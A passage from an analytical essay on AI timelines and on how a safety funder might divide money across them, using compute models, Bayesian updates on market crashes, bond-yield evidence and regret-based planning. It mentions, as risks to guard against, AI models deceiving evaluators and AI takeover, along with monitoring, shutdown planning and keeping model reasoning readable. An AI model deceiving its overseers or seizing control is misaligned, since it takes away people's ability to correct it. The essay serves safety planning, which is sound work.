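where L is human research labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. As AI takes over more tasks, people concentrate on fewer and fewer, so 1 − f shrinks and each remaining task gets more attention. At the middle of Kwa's ranges ζ is about 0.7, so halving C immediately slows software progress by roughly 38%. Rising automation can then make up some of the loss.

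Kwa's median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. That date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly better models lead to more automation. How the work divides between labour and compute makes little difference, because both keep growing quickly in the model. These results don't show that timelines are insensitive to a crash. Kwa assumed a fixed path for compute, with 2.6-fold growth a year until 2029 and slower growth after that, and did not report results for other paths.

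Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or people deliberately slow it down. Kwa describes a wall as slower growth in compute and human labour from about 2030, together with researchers making no breakthroughs in model design and developers finding nothing new worth spending money on. A crash by itself could slow growth in compute and hiring, but it would not obviously stop people from having new ideas.

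The AI Futures Model, built by the group behind AI 2027, also indicates how much compute matters. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the group's median forecast for a superhuman coder about five years later than its previous forecast. About one of those years came from expecting slower growth in compute and staff, and about one more came from accounting for the compute that experiments need. Most of the progress in the group's simulations comes from software, but part of that software progress also depends on compute.

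New evidence about capability has moved AI Futures Project's forecasts by similar amounts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

None of these forecasts includes a crash. The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and uses compute projections from the previous December. After December but before the sell-off, one of the forecasters became more optimistic about AI investment. The model can now estimate what would happen if developers had less compute, but the update gives no figure for this.

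A two-year slump in chip sales would probably delay transformative AI by between several months and three years. The delay would be near the low end if AI systems made up for much of the missing compute, and near the high end if progress depended almost entirely on chips. A much longer delay would take a much longer slump, like the one after the railway mania, or a crash that coincided with some other obstacle. An ordinary crash would move a 2029 arrival to 2032 at the latest, still several years before the theory from the funder's ten-year project would be ready.

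## How much each kind of evidence should move timelines

Besides delaying AI, a crash might be evidence about how close transformative AI was in the first place. To judge how strong that evidence is, a planner has to ask how much more probable a crash would be in one kind of future than in another. This is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | H) / P(evidence | not H)

H is a hypothesis, such as "transformative AI arrives within five years", and P(evidence | H) is the chance of seeing the evidence if H is true. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not H is true has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in H, however dramatic the evidence is.

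The update is easiest to calculate with odds, which are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities,

new odds = old odds × LR

### A crash followed by steady progress

Suppose that in December 2026 a planner gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, so the odds are 1. The planner thinks AI shares have a 30% chance of crashing in the next two years if transformative AI arrives within the five-year period, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. If shares crash, the odds fall to 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, or a probability of about 43%.

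Over the same two years, time horizons keep growing on trend. The planner had thought this 80% likely if transformative AI was close and 40% likely if it wasn't, so seeing it doubles the odds that transformative AI is close to 1.5, a probability of 60%. Despite the crash, the planner ends up with shorter timelines than before.

The overall chance of a crash doesn't affect how far a crash should move timelines. If the planner had put the two chances at 60% and 80%, the ratio would still be 0.75. Someone who is certain that AI is a bubble, and expects it to burst in either future, should not change their timelines when it bursts.

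Other inputs matter more:

| Change to the example | After the crash | After the crash and the steady trend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 60% |
| Crash 20% likely if AI is close, 60% if not | 25% | 40% |
| Steady trend 80% likely if AI is close, 20% if not | 43% | 75% |
| Steady trend 80% likely if AI is close, 70% if not | 43% | 46% |
| Planner starts at 20% | 16% | 27% |
| Planner starts at 80% | 75% | 86% |

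The starting estimate affects the result most. After that, the result depends mostly on how likely the trend would be to continue if transformative AI were not close, a number people seldom state. Someone whose main alternative is arrival in 2035 should expect two more years of steady progress anyway, so 70% is reasonable and that progress is weak evidence. Someone who thinks current methods will either succeed or fail soon should use something closer to 20%.

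A broken trend would be more informative than a steady one. On the original numbers, a break is 20% likely if transformative AI is close and 60% likely if it isn't, so seeing one would lower the planner's probability that it is close from 50% to 25%. A steady trend alone would raise that probability only to 67%. Two years without a crash would raise it from 50% to 54%, since anyone who would lengthen their timelines after a crash should shorten them slightly when none happens.

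### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying ratios works only if each piece of evidence adds something to the ones before it. If A has already happened, the right ratio for B is

P(B | A, H) / P(B | A, not H)

Suppose the capability trend breaks, investors notice, and AI shares crash. The break lowers the planner's estimate from 50% to 25%, and multiplying the odds by 0.75 for the crash lowers it to 20%. But if shares fell only because the trend broke, the crash adds no information and the estimate should stay at 25%.

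Rising benchmark scores can also be counted more than once. If one improvement in training raised scores on five benchmarks, the five results are close to a single piece of evidence. Starting from even odds, with a likelihood ratio of 2 for each benchmark, the probability should then be closer to 67%. Treating the results as independent would give odds of 32 to 1, or 97%.

A connection between two events can also make the evidence stronger. A crash makes chips harder to pay for, so a trend is less likely to continue after one, especially if current methods were already reaching their limits. The planner might then lower 80% and 40% to 75% and 30%, and end at 65% instead of 60%.

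A less obvious way to double count the damage from a crash is to update on the crash and then add another year for lost chips. The 30% chance of a crash "if transformative AI arrives within five years" already accounts for this damage, because futures in which a crash delays arrival past five years are counted as ones where the condition fails.

### What real interest rates suggest

Share prices are hard to read as forecasts of transformative AI, so some economists look at interest rates. In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI, real interest rates (rates minus inflation) would be high. People who expect to be far richer in ten years, or who expect AI to kill everyone, have little reason to save now, so savings would become scarce and borrowers would have to pay more for them.

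The simplest version of this is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, g is economic growth, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including the chance of dying), and σ is how much they want to keep their spending even over time. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set the threshold for beneficial transformative AI at economic growth of 30% a year. Real interest rates in their data had never exceeded 5%, and the American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were making an enormous mistake.

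"Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates" uses data from inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries to support the link between growth and interest rates. Its evidence on extinction is necessarily indirect. For example, when a new AIDS treatment lengthened people's lives in Malawi, they saved more.

The 31% figure assumes that everyone is certain. Uncertainty makes the effect much smaller, because lenders care mostly about the futures in which repayment will be useful to them. Say there is a probability p of transformative AI within T years, after which money is worthless to the lender. The repayment has to be 1/(1 − p) times as large to compensate, which adds

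Δr = −ln(1 − p) / T

to the yearly rate. In percentage points, that gives:

| Chance of transformative AI during the loan | 5-year loan | 10-year loan | 30-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 13.9 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

Thirty-year rates are therefore a poor test, since even a 50% chance of transformative AI adds only 2.3 points, which ordinary economic changes can also do. Ten-year rates are better for judging short timelines. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. If the whole rise came from expectations of transformative AI, it would imply a chance of only about 12% within ten years. The planner's estimate of 50% within five years would require a ten-year rate at least seven points higher than it would otherwise be.

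Halperin makes a similarly limited claim in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). In March the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75%, high for recent decades but within historical norms. Halperin thinks investors can't be confidently expecting 30% growth soon with rates at that level, but that it would be hard to tell from rates whether they expected 5%.

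It is also unclear whether AI expectations caused the rise in yields. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, points to heavy borrowing by AI companies, government deficits and expected increases in central bank rates. Borrowing to build data centres pushes rates up even if the data centres never produce transformative AI. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reports a more optimistic view from Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank, who thinks investors may be expecting an AI productivity boom.

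Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, treats the fall in AI shares in early November as a natural experiment. If AI had been pushing up long-term yields, they should have fallen with the shares. The two-year and ten-year yields did fall that week, but the yield investors expected for the decade after those ten years did not, so Brooks blames government debt, though this rests on only one week of data. Yields had fallen sharply during the sell-off in October, but MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) attributes this to panic buying of safe bonds, which is weak evidence of what anyone expects from AI in 2031.

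### Bond yields around model releases

A better test uses many pieces of AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compares changes in US government bond yields around 30 dates with changes around thousands of randomly drawn sets of dates. On each of the 30 dates, which fall between November 2022 and December 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

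Bond yields fell around the model releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. They should have risen if investors took impressive models as a sign of faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi used the forecasting site Metaculus to split the releases into two groups. Forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17.

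The pattern held in several checks, including dropping any three dates, although dropping some combinations made it statistically insignificant. The result for all 30 releases was also clearer when measured over three weeks on either side of a release than over six.

In a standard model, the average release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 or 2.9 points. Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. It would be odd if investors kept lowering their expectations of AI as it improved.

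One possibility is that the gains go to other people. Workers who expect to lose their wages have good reason to save, even if the economy is about to boom. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which safe interest rates fall to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. Yet in Maresca's earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, because people compete to own wealth before AI arrives. Chow and colleagues had anticipated the objection about inequality, and replied that rich investors have the most influence on prices and would want to spend more now.

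Good news about AI could also make government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, points out that faster growth raises American tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of yearly productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully took it into account. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insuring American government debt against default mostly didn't respond to the releases, which is some evidence against this effect.

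The risk of disaster also makes market prices harder to interpret. The prospect of extinction should raise interest rates, but the prospect of a disaster that leaves survivors poorer should lower them, because it gives people a reason to save. It could affect share prices too. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI wrote largely from Chen's outline, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking their livelihoods. If the chance of that is 1% each year, AI shares in the model cost about twice as much, relative to their dividends, as other shares. High AI share prices in this model partly reflect fear, so a fall could mean that investors had become less worried.

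Finally, perhaps too few traders bet on transformative AI for prices to reflect it. Chow and colleagues estimated that if investors were wrong, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in American government bonds alone. But a trader who expects transformative AI in 2031 needs other investors to change their minds well before then, because winnings that arrive afterwards may be worthless. People who believe in short timelines may find it easier to start a company than to trade on that belief.

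Professional investors have used AI to explain both rising and falling yields. Manoukian linked AI to the rise, while PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* cites the falls around model releases and argues that AI may lower real rates. If a belief in transformative AI is compatible with yields moving in either direction, changes in yields have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely move timelines.

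The level of rates is somewhat more useful. A planner might think a ten-year real rate below 3% is 95% likely if transformative AI is more than five years away and 60% likely if it isn't, since investors could easily fail to see it coming. A rate below 3% would then lower a 50% probability of transformative AI within five years to 39%. A planner who trusts investors more, and so uses 20% instead of 60%, would lower it to 17%. This adjustment applies only once, and many planners' starting estimates already include it because rates have been low by this standard for years.

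### Combining outside and inside views

Chow and colleagues call their argument the best "outside view" of AI timelines but recommend treating it as one model among several. An outside view is a probability estimate based on comparable past cases, without considering the details of the present one. An inside view is based on a model of how the present case works, for example an extrapolation of time horizons.

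The outside view protects against trusting one's own model too much, but its estimates depend on which past cases the forecaster chooses for comparison. A forecaster who chooses the agricultural and industrial revolutions has two cases in roughly 12,000 years, which puts the chance of another in any five years below 0.1%. The chance is far higher if the forecaster instead looks at computing trends that had already lasted several years and asks whether one will continue for another two.

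When neither view is clearly right, a planner can average them. Suppose the outside view gives a 10% chance of transformative AI within five years and the inside view gives 60%. The simple average is 35%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, √(0.11 × 1.5) ≈ 0.41, which is a probability of about 29%. The choice of weights matters more than the choice of averaging method, since putting three-quarters of the weight on the inside view gives about 48%. Measured trends probably deserve most of the weight for the next two years and much less for the next twenty, because long-range forecasts of dates have done poorly.

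Funders should average probabilities rather than dates. A funder who finds 2029 and 2045 equally plausible might average the two and plan for 2037. The ten-year theory project would then seem to finish just in time, but by the funder's own estimate there is an even chance that it will finish seven years too late.

The last adjustment is to set the width of the range by the size of past errors. Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals have contained the truth only half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, the intervals should have been about 1.9 times as wide, because an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations each way and a 50% interval extends 0.67.

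Intervals for waiting times are best widened as ratios. If the forecaster's median is two years and the interval runs from one year to four, each end is a factor of 2 away from the median. Raising 2 to the power of 1.9 gives about 3.7, so the new interval runs from about six months to seven and a half years. This allows for both earlier and much later arrival. People often cite the unreliability of forecasts only as a reason to expect AI later, although AI forecasters have erred in both directions.

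### What should change a planner's mind

The table applies the same method to evidence a planner might see in the next two years. The numbers are again illustrative, and each row starts from 50%. Writing such numbers down beforehand helps, because after a crash almost anyone can persuade themselves that it was a decisive sign.

| Observation | Chance if transformative AI is within five years | Chance if it isn't | 50% becomes |
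|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons stall over several releases | 5% | 25% | 17% |
| Much larger training runs fail to produce better models | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Chip orders fall for a year | 10% | 25% | 29% |
| AI becomes good at choosing research questions | 60% | 25% | 71% |
| AI shares crash | 30% | 40% | 43% |
| Press coverage turns against AI | 50% | 55% | 48% |
| Gartner moves AI agents into the trough | 70% | 75% | 48% |

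Time horizons measure capability directly, so a stall in their growth should move timelines a lot. One disappointing release isn't enough to show a stall, since a single estimate can be several times too high or too low. But at the 131-day doubling time, horizons should grow about fourfold in nine months. If several companies' models showed no growth in that time, measurement error would be an unlikely explanation, unless the tests had become too easy to show improvement.

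Failed training runs could show that extra computing power no longer improves capability much, which would slow progress even if money remained plentiful. These failures are hard to see from outside because companies rarely publicize them, and a single failure may be due to an engineering mistake. Failures at two or three companies that had tried a similar increase in scale would be much stronger evidence.

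Chip orders give early warning because companies place them long before they train models on the chips. Planners should count computing power across all suppliers, since Nvidia's sales could fall because a competitor was doing well or because chips had become cheaper. A drop in orders should move timelines less than a stall would, because installed compute would keep growing for some time afterward.

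If AI systems showed good judgement about which research questions to ask, that would be strong evidence for shorter timelines, because this judgement is one of the main things they still seem to lack.

Share prices deserve little weight, partly because they hardly seem to respond to news about AI capabilities. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no differently around model releases than around randomly chosen dates. AI shares also fell in autumn 2026 partly for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

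Press coverage is weaker evidence still, because journalists report on falling share prices, so a planner who counts both is largely counting the same event twice. When Gartner places AI agents in the trough of its hype cycle, that adds even less. The hype cycle predicts a trough for nearly every technology that people get excited about, so AI agents would probably end up there whether transformative AI was three years away or thirty.

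## Choosing safety work under uncertain timelines

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Planners could try to forecast better, or they could worry less about the date and look for safety work that would be worth doing whether transformative AI arrives in 2029 or in 2045.

There are good reasons to choose safety work that would be useful across a wide range of timelines. Forecasts of dates more than ten years away have a poor record, and experts still disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive. They may go on disagreeing until it is almost here. A plan built around a best guess does very well if the guess is right, but may achieve nothing if it is wrong. Engineers face a similar problem when they design a bridge, so they build it to survive a wide range of storms and earthquakes rather than just the weather they expect.

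### Robust decision making and regret

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, turned this attitude into a method called robust decision making. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, designed it for "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how probable the outcomes are or how good each would be. AI timelines arguably qualify on all three counts. The method goes roughly like this:

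1. Build a large and deliberately varied set of plausible futures, from hundreds to millions of them.
2. Propose a strategy and have a computer search for futures in which it does badly.
3. Change the strategy to deal with those failures, then search again.
4. Stop when the remaining failures are ones the decision-makers can accept, and state openly what they are.

When choosing safety work, considering a variety of futures matters more than predicting any single one accurately. For the Chicago world's fair of 1893, 74 commentators predicted what American life would be like in the 1990s. One foresaw that businesses would communicate electrically, and another expected three hours to be a long day's work. Some of the forecasts were good, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones.

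When Lempert and colleagues applied the method to economic growth and the environment, they found that no fixed strategy was robust. Robust strategies are usually adaptive, specifying which actions to take first, which trends to watch, and what to do if those trends change.

To compare strategies, the method uses regret, which is the gap between what a choice achieved and what the best choice for that future would have achieved:

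Regret(j, f) = max over k of Performance(k, f) − Performance(j, f)

Here j is the strategy chosen, f is the future that happens, and k runs through all the strategies under consideration.

Take the funder's two projects, the tests for deceptive behaviour and the ten-year theory, and add a programme that trains researchers who can switch problems. The table shows invented scores for how much good each would do if transformative AI arrived in a given year, with the regret in brackets:

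| Work | 2029 | 2035 | 2045 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for deceptive behaviour | 10 (0) | 5 (4) | 1 (11) | 11 |
| Training researchers | 2 (8) | 9 (0) | 7 (5) | 8 |
| Ten-year theory | 0 (10) | 2 (7) | 12 (0) | 10 |

The statistician L. J. Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. Here the rule selects training researchers, because that choice is never disastrous, although it is nearly so if the 2029 timeline proves right.

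Splitting the budget evenly between tests and theory does even better, with a largest regret of 5.5, if a half-funded project does half as much good. But a half-funded theory project may produce no theory at all, and then the advantage disappears.

The rule's obvious weakness is that it ignores probability. Suppose the theory would be worth 25 in 2045 instead of 12. Its largest regret is still 10, but the largest regret for training rises to 18 and for tests to 24, so the rule now favours theory. It would do so even if the funder thought there was only a 1% chance of AI taking until 2045. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that minimax regret can be too sensitive to unlikely events with large consequences, and add that people can manipulate a group decision by lying about the weights they give to different futures. They use regret mainly to find where a plan fails, and leave the final choice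 to human judgement.

Comparing scenarios without assigning probabilities still involves judging how likely they are. The table has no column for 2027, which amounts to treating that arrival date as impossible. Deciding which futures are plausible enough to include can matter as much as an explicit forecast.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises an interview in which Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, lists minimising regret among fourteen common errors and recommends maximising expected impact instead. He is talking mostly about the feeling of regret. People avoid long projects that are good bets because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made five years of their work obsolete. Savage's regret is a calculation, but Ord's criticism applies to minimax regret too, because a funder who follows it may give up a lot of expected good to avoid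 doing much worse than the best alternative in one scenario.

If the three dates have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the expected scores in the original table are 6.7 for tests, 5.1 for training and 3.0 for theory. A funder who trusts those probabilities should choose tests, even though that option has the largest possible regret.

### Betting by probability and leverage

A funder can split its budget among projects aimed at different timelines. How much should go to each timeline depends on how quickly returns diminish.

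Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. If the difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million raises the chance of success about as much as increasing it from $10 million to $20 million.

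Let pᵢ be the probability of timeline i, xᵢ the money aimed at it, and Lᵢ the leverage, meaning how much good extra money does if that timeline turns out to be the true one. To avoid counting diminishing returns twice, measure leverage at the same level of spending for every timeline. The expected good is then

V = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ ln xᵢ

The budget is best when the last dollar does equal good everywhere, because otherwise the funder could gain by moving a dollar. The last dollar on timeline i is worth pᵢLᵢ/xᵢ, so each timeline should get

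share of budget = pᵢLᵢ / Σ pⱼLⱼ

Suppose the funder gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years (short), a 30% chance of arriving between 2032 and 2040 (medium) and a 20% chance of arriving later (long), with leverage of 1, 1.5 and 1 respectively. Multiplying each probability by its leverage gives 0.50, 0.45 and 0.20, which add up to 1.15. Dividing each product by that total gives shares of about 43%, 39% and 17%.

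Suppose the funder now gets news like that in the earlier examples. There, a crash in AI shares lowered the probability of the short timeline from 50% to 43%, a crash followed by steady progress raised it to 60%, and a stall in time horizons cut it to 17%. The table keeps the ratio between the probabilities of the other two timelines fixed. Its last column shows the loss from leaving the budget unchanged, expressed as the share of a well-divided budget that the funder would have to waste to lose as much.

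| News | Short | Medium | Long | Cost of not adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 39% | 17% | – |
| AI shares crash | 37% | 44% | 19% | about 1% |
| Crash, then steady progress | 54% | 32% | 14% | about 2% |
| Time horizons stall | 14% | 60% | 27% | about 19% |

Funders should respond to moderate news with moderate shifts in spending. After a crash, a funder with $10 million should move less than $700,000 away from the short timeline, and would lose very little by moving nothing. Moving money would probably do more harm than good if it meant cancelling a project halfway through. Ignoring a stall in capability, however, would be like wasting almost a fifth of the budget. Even after a stall, the funder should keep 14% of the budget on the short timeline.

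But the formula gives the best division of all funders' combined money, so a single funder should take into account what others are spending. Suppose other funders spend $60 million on the short timeline, $20 million on the medium one and $10 million on the long one. A new funder with $10 million and the original probabilities should put about $7.7 million into the medium timeline, $2.3 million into the long one and nothing into the short one, even though it considers the short timeline the most likely of the three.

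The ideal split also depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. If returns diminish more slowly, with the square root of spending, the ideal shares become about 51%, 41% and 8%. If they didn't diminish at all, the whole budget would go to the short timeline. Nobody has measured how returns to AI safety funding diminish, so exact percentages would be false precision.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection to betting by probability. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that probability estimates of AI risk have no proper foundation, because there is neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model to base them on. Forecasters' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason for governments not to impose costly restrictions based on one person's estimate. It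 is less persuasive for a private funder, who has to divide the budget somehow. There is also better evidence about timelines than about the probability of catastrophe, since researchers can at least measure capability trends.

### Which timelines offer more leverage

People who agree on probabilities can still disagree sharply about leverage. *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post, gives worlds a multiplier of 3 if the important decisions come before 2029 and ⅓ if they come after 2036. Applying multipliers of 3, 1 and ⅓ to the funder's three timelines makes the shares 80%, 16% and 4%. This changes the short timeline's share by about 37 percentage points, compared with 7 for a market crash, so the funder would do better to spend time thinking about leverage than reading about Nvidia.

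#### Short timelines first

The post takes its case for focusing on short timelines largely from Ryan Greenblatt. If transformative AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each of them contributes more. They can also choose more useful work, because they probably know which companies and countries will build it, with what techniques, and who will be in government at the time.

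Another argument for preparing for early AI is that people who do so can make a new plan if it doesn't arrive, whereas people who prepare for late AI get no second chance if it comes early (Delaney, *What timelines to act on*). But Delaney concedes that some long-term work, such as building a community, has to happen in sequence and can't be rushed at the end. If the funder concentrates on tests until 2031 and only then starts the ten-year theory, the theory will be ready in 2041 instead of 2036, so the funder can still prepare for late AI, but less well.

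According to Delaney, the level of risk can be a reason to focus on either short or long timelines. Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out fine should worry most about it arriving unusually early, since much of the remaining danger lies there. Someone who thinks disaster is very likely may prefer to work on long timelines, because those give people a realistic chance of preventing it. Overall, Delaney leans towards shorter timelines and suggests planning around the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived.

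#### Work that compounds

The case for longer timelines starts from the fact that some work grows. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, an essay from 2014, sorts the reasons for working early or late:

- Nearsightedness favours waiting. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, so early research may address the wrong problem.
- Course setting favours starting early, since a field that is heading in the wrong direction wastes more the longer it continues.
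- Self-improvement, such as education or better management, also pays off for longer if it comes first.
- Growth favours early work too. An hour spent recruiting people could lead to a hundred extra hours of work later.
- Serial depth favours an early start on research in which each step depends on the one before.

Ord concluded that people should concentrate on setting direction and growing the field for the following decade, and leave most specialised research until later. Doing that research immediately might have less than a tenth of the value of doing it closer to the arrival of human-level AI. But Ord relied on surveys in which the median date for human-level AI was 2040 or 2050. If a funder thinks transformative AI has an even chance of arriving within five years, the same reasoning supports much more direct research now, because the threat may already be close enough to see.

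Cotton-Barratt put numbers on this disagreement a year later, comparing AI within 20 years ("soon") with AI 20 to 70 years away ("later"). In the first model, today's work has no effect on how much work other people do:

value of soon ÷ value of later = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (total work if later ÷ total work if soon)

The median estimates from a handful of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work on early AI was about three times as valuable as one on later AI, even though early AI was much less likely.

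The second model assumes that work on a problem leads to more work. If a funder raises the total amount of work ever done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is equally useful whenever the problem becomes urgent, so a long wait no longer makes the work less valuable. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. People had done about three times as much work on later AI as on earlier AI, so the ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable.

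So the answer depended on whether the work was the kind that grows, and it was very sensitive to the inputs. Colleagues' estimates of the last ratio in the first model ranged from 1.4 to 30, which alone would move the answer from about 0.5 to about 10. Cotton-Barratt claimed only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that people might be neglecting the early scenarios. That advice has held up well, since both 2029 and 2035 fall within what counted as "soon" in 2015.

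#### The value of what gets saved

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds something that the older models left out. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one, so

impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Two researchers at Forethought compared three dates for full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. They estimated that a future without an AI takeover would be worth about 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because very rapid progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They valued the 2035 future about 55–90% above the 2045 one because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence over AI that arrives later. On these estimates, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as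 cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

The 1.5 leverage figure in the budget example is at the upper end of that range and is only a rough estimate. Forethought describes many of the inputs as "illegible guesses" and says that the same people might have reached a different ranking on another day. The estimate for 2045 also depends heavily on China overtaking the United States, which is far from certain.

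Its advice on who should do what is more useful. Experienced researchers and policy people who can start immediately should probably concentrate on short timelines, where skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should lean towards timelines of about 2035, since tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two. With more time, they can pay for new organisations and perhaps for large numbers of AI researchers. The safety community's resources have also been growing. Forethought cites historical growth of 10–25% a year in the effective altruism community, which funds a good deal of AI safety work. At those rates, resources would be 1.3 to 2 times today's level in three years and 2.4 to 7.5 times in nine, if no crash interrupted the growth.

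The case for a threefold multiplier on short timelines rests largely on neglect, which is easy to count twice. A funder who subtracts what others are already spending, as in the $10 million example, has accounted for neglect and shouldn't also raise the leverage figure because of it. The rest of the case is mostly the advantage of aiming at a world that people can already see. That is probably worth something, but a factor of three looks high. The post describes its numbers as a crude adaptation of survey answers to a slightly different question.

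### Sorting work by time to pay off

A project that takes t years is largely wasted if AI arrives first. Its value is therefore roughly

value if finished in time × P(AI takes longer than t years)

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord uses the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. Ord gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. That loss is small if the book was several times better than the next best use of Ord's time. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

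The funder in this example has shorter timelines than Ord and should discount long projects more. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, there is about an 80% chance that AI takes more than two years to arrive and a 33% chance that it takes more than ten. The theory project must therefore have nearly two and a half times the potential benefit of the tests to be equally attractive, which is demanding but conceivable.

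Time to pay off is only half of the matter, since the funder also needs to know what happens if the plan changes. The entries in this table are rough judgements:

| Work | Time to pay off | If timelines change |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring models | Months to two years | Easy to redirect; individual tests go out of date, but staff and software can move to new models |
| Incident response | Months to three years | Easy to redirect; also useful for failures that have nothing to do with advanced AI |
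| Interpretability | One year for tools, five or more for a general theory | Partly reusable; methods may not work on a new kind of model |
| Training researchers | One or two years for short courses, five or more for doctorates | People can change topic, but nobody gets the training years back |
| State capacity | Two to ten years | Slow to build and to redirect; useful under almost any timeline once it exists |

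Testing and monitoring seem most valuable if advanced AI comes early, but they retain some value if it doesn't, because a team that knows how to test 2027 models will have a head start on testing 2035 models. Incident response means preparing to detect, report and contain failures, for example by deciding in advance who can shut a system down. It costs less than most research, and planning for it doesn't require agreement on timelines.

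Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, includes both short-term and long-term work. A tool that helps developers catch deception in current models is a short-term project, while a complete account of how neural networks represent goals is more like a ten-year one. Funders who group both under one heading may believe they have hedged against uncertain timelines when all their money is in one kind of work.

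The value of training also depends on when AI arrives. *Timelines to what?* compares starting work in January 2027 with first taking a two-year master's degree in public policy that makes the person 40% more effective afterwards. The degree comes out slightly ahead when they spread AI's arrival over several possible dates, but behind when they give extra weight to the years before 2029. The post suggests that a degree is still a fairly flexible investment, because the graduate can work on whatever turns out to matter. A researcher who spends the same two years on a problem specific to AI in 2045 has to guess what AI will look like then.

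State capacity means governments' ability to understand AI and act on it, for instance by employing people who can evaluate a model. Delaney thinks policy work in the United States matters on almost all timelines, while policy work in China and in middle-sized powers matters more on longer ones. Hiring a few technical staff can help within a year, but building a competent agency takes much longer, and a new government may dismantle it.

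Some safety work is useful immediately and becomes more valuable with time. Ord's example is a norm against training models to reason in ways that people can't read. Today's models often write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which lets researchers check it for signs of trouble. The norm would help with next year's models, and Ord argues that it becomes harder to break the longer it lasts. Such opportunities may be rare, but they suit a robust strategy better than a compromise project that is mediocre on every timeline.

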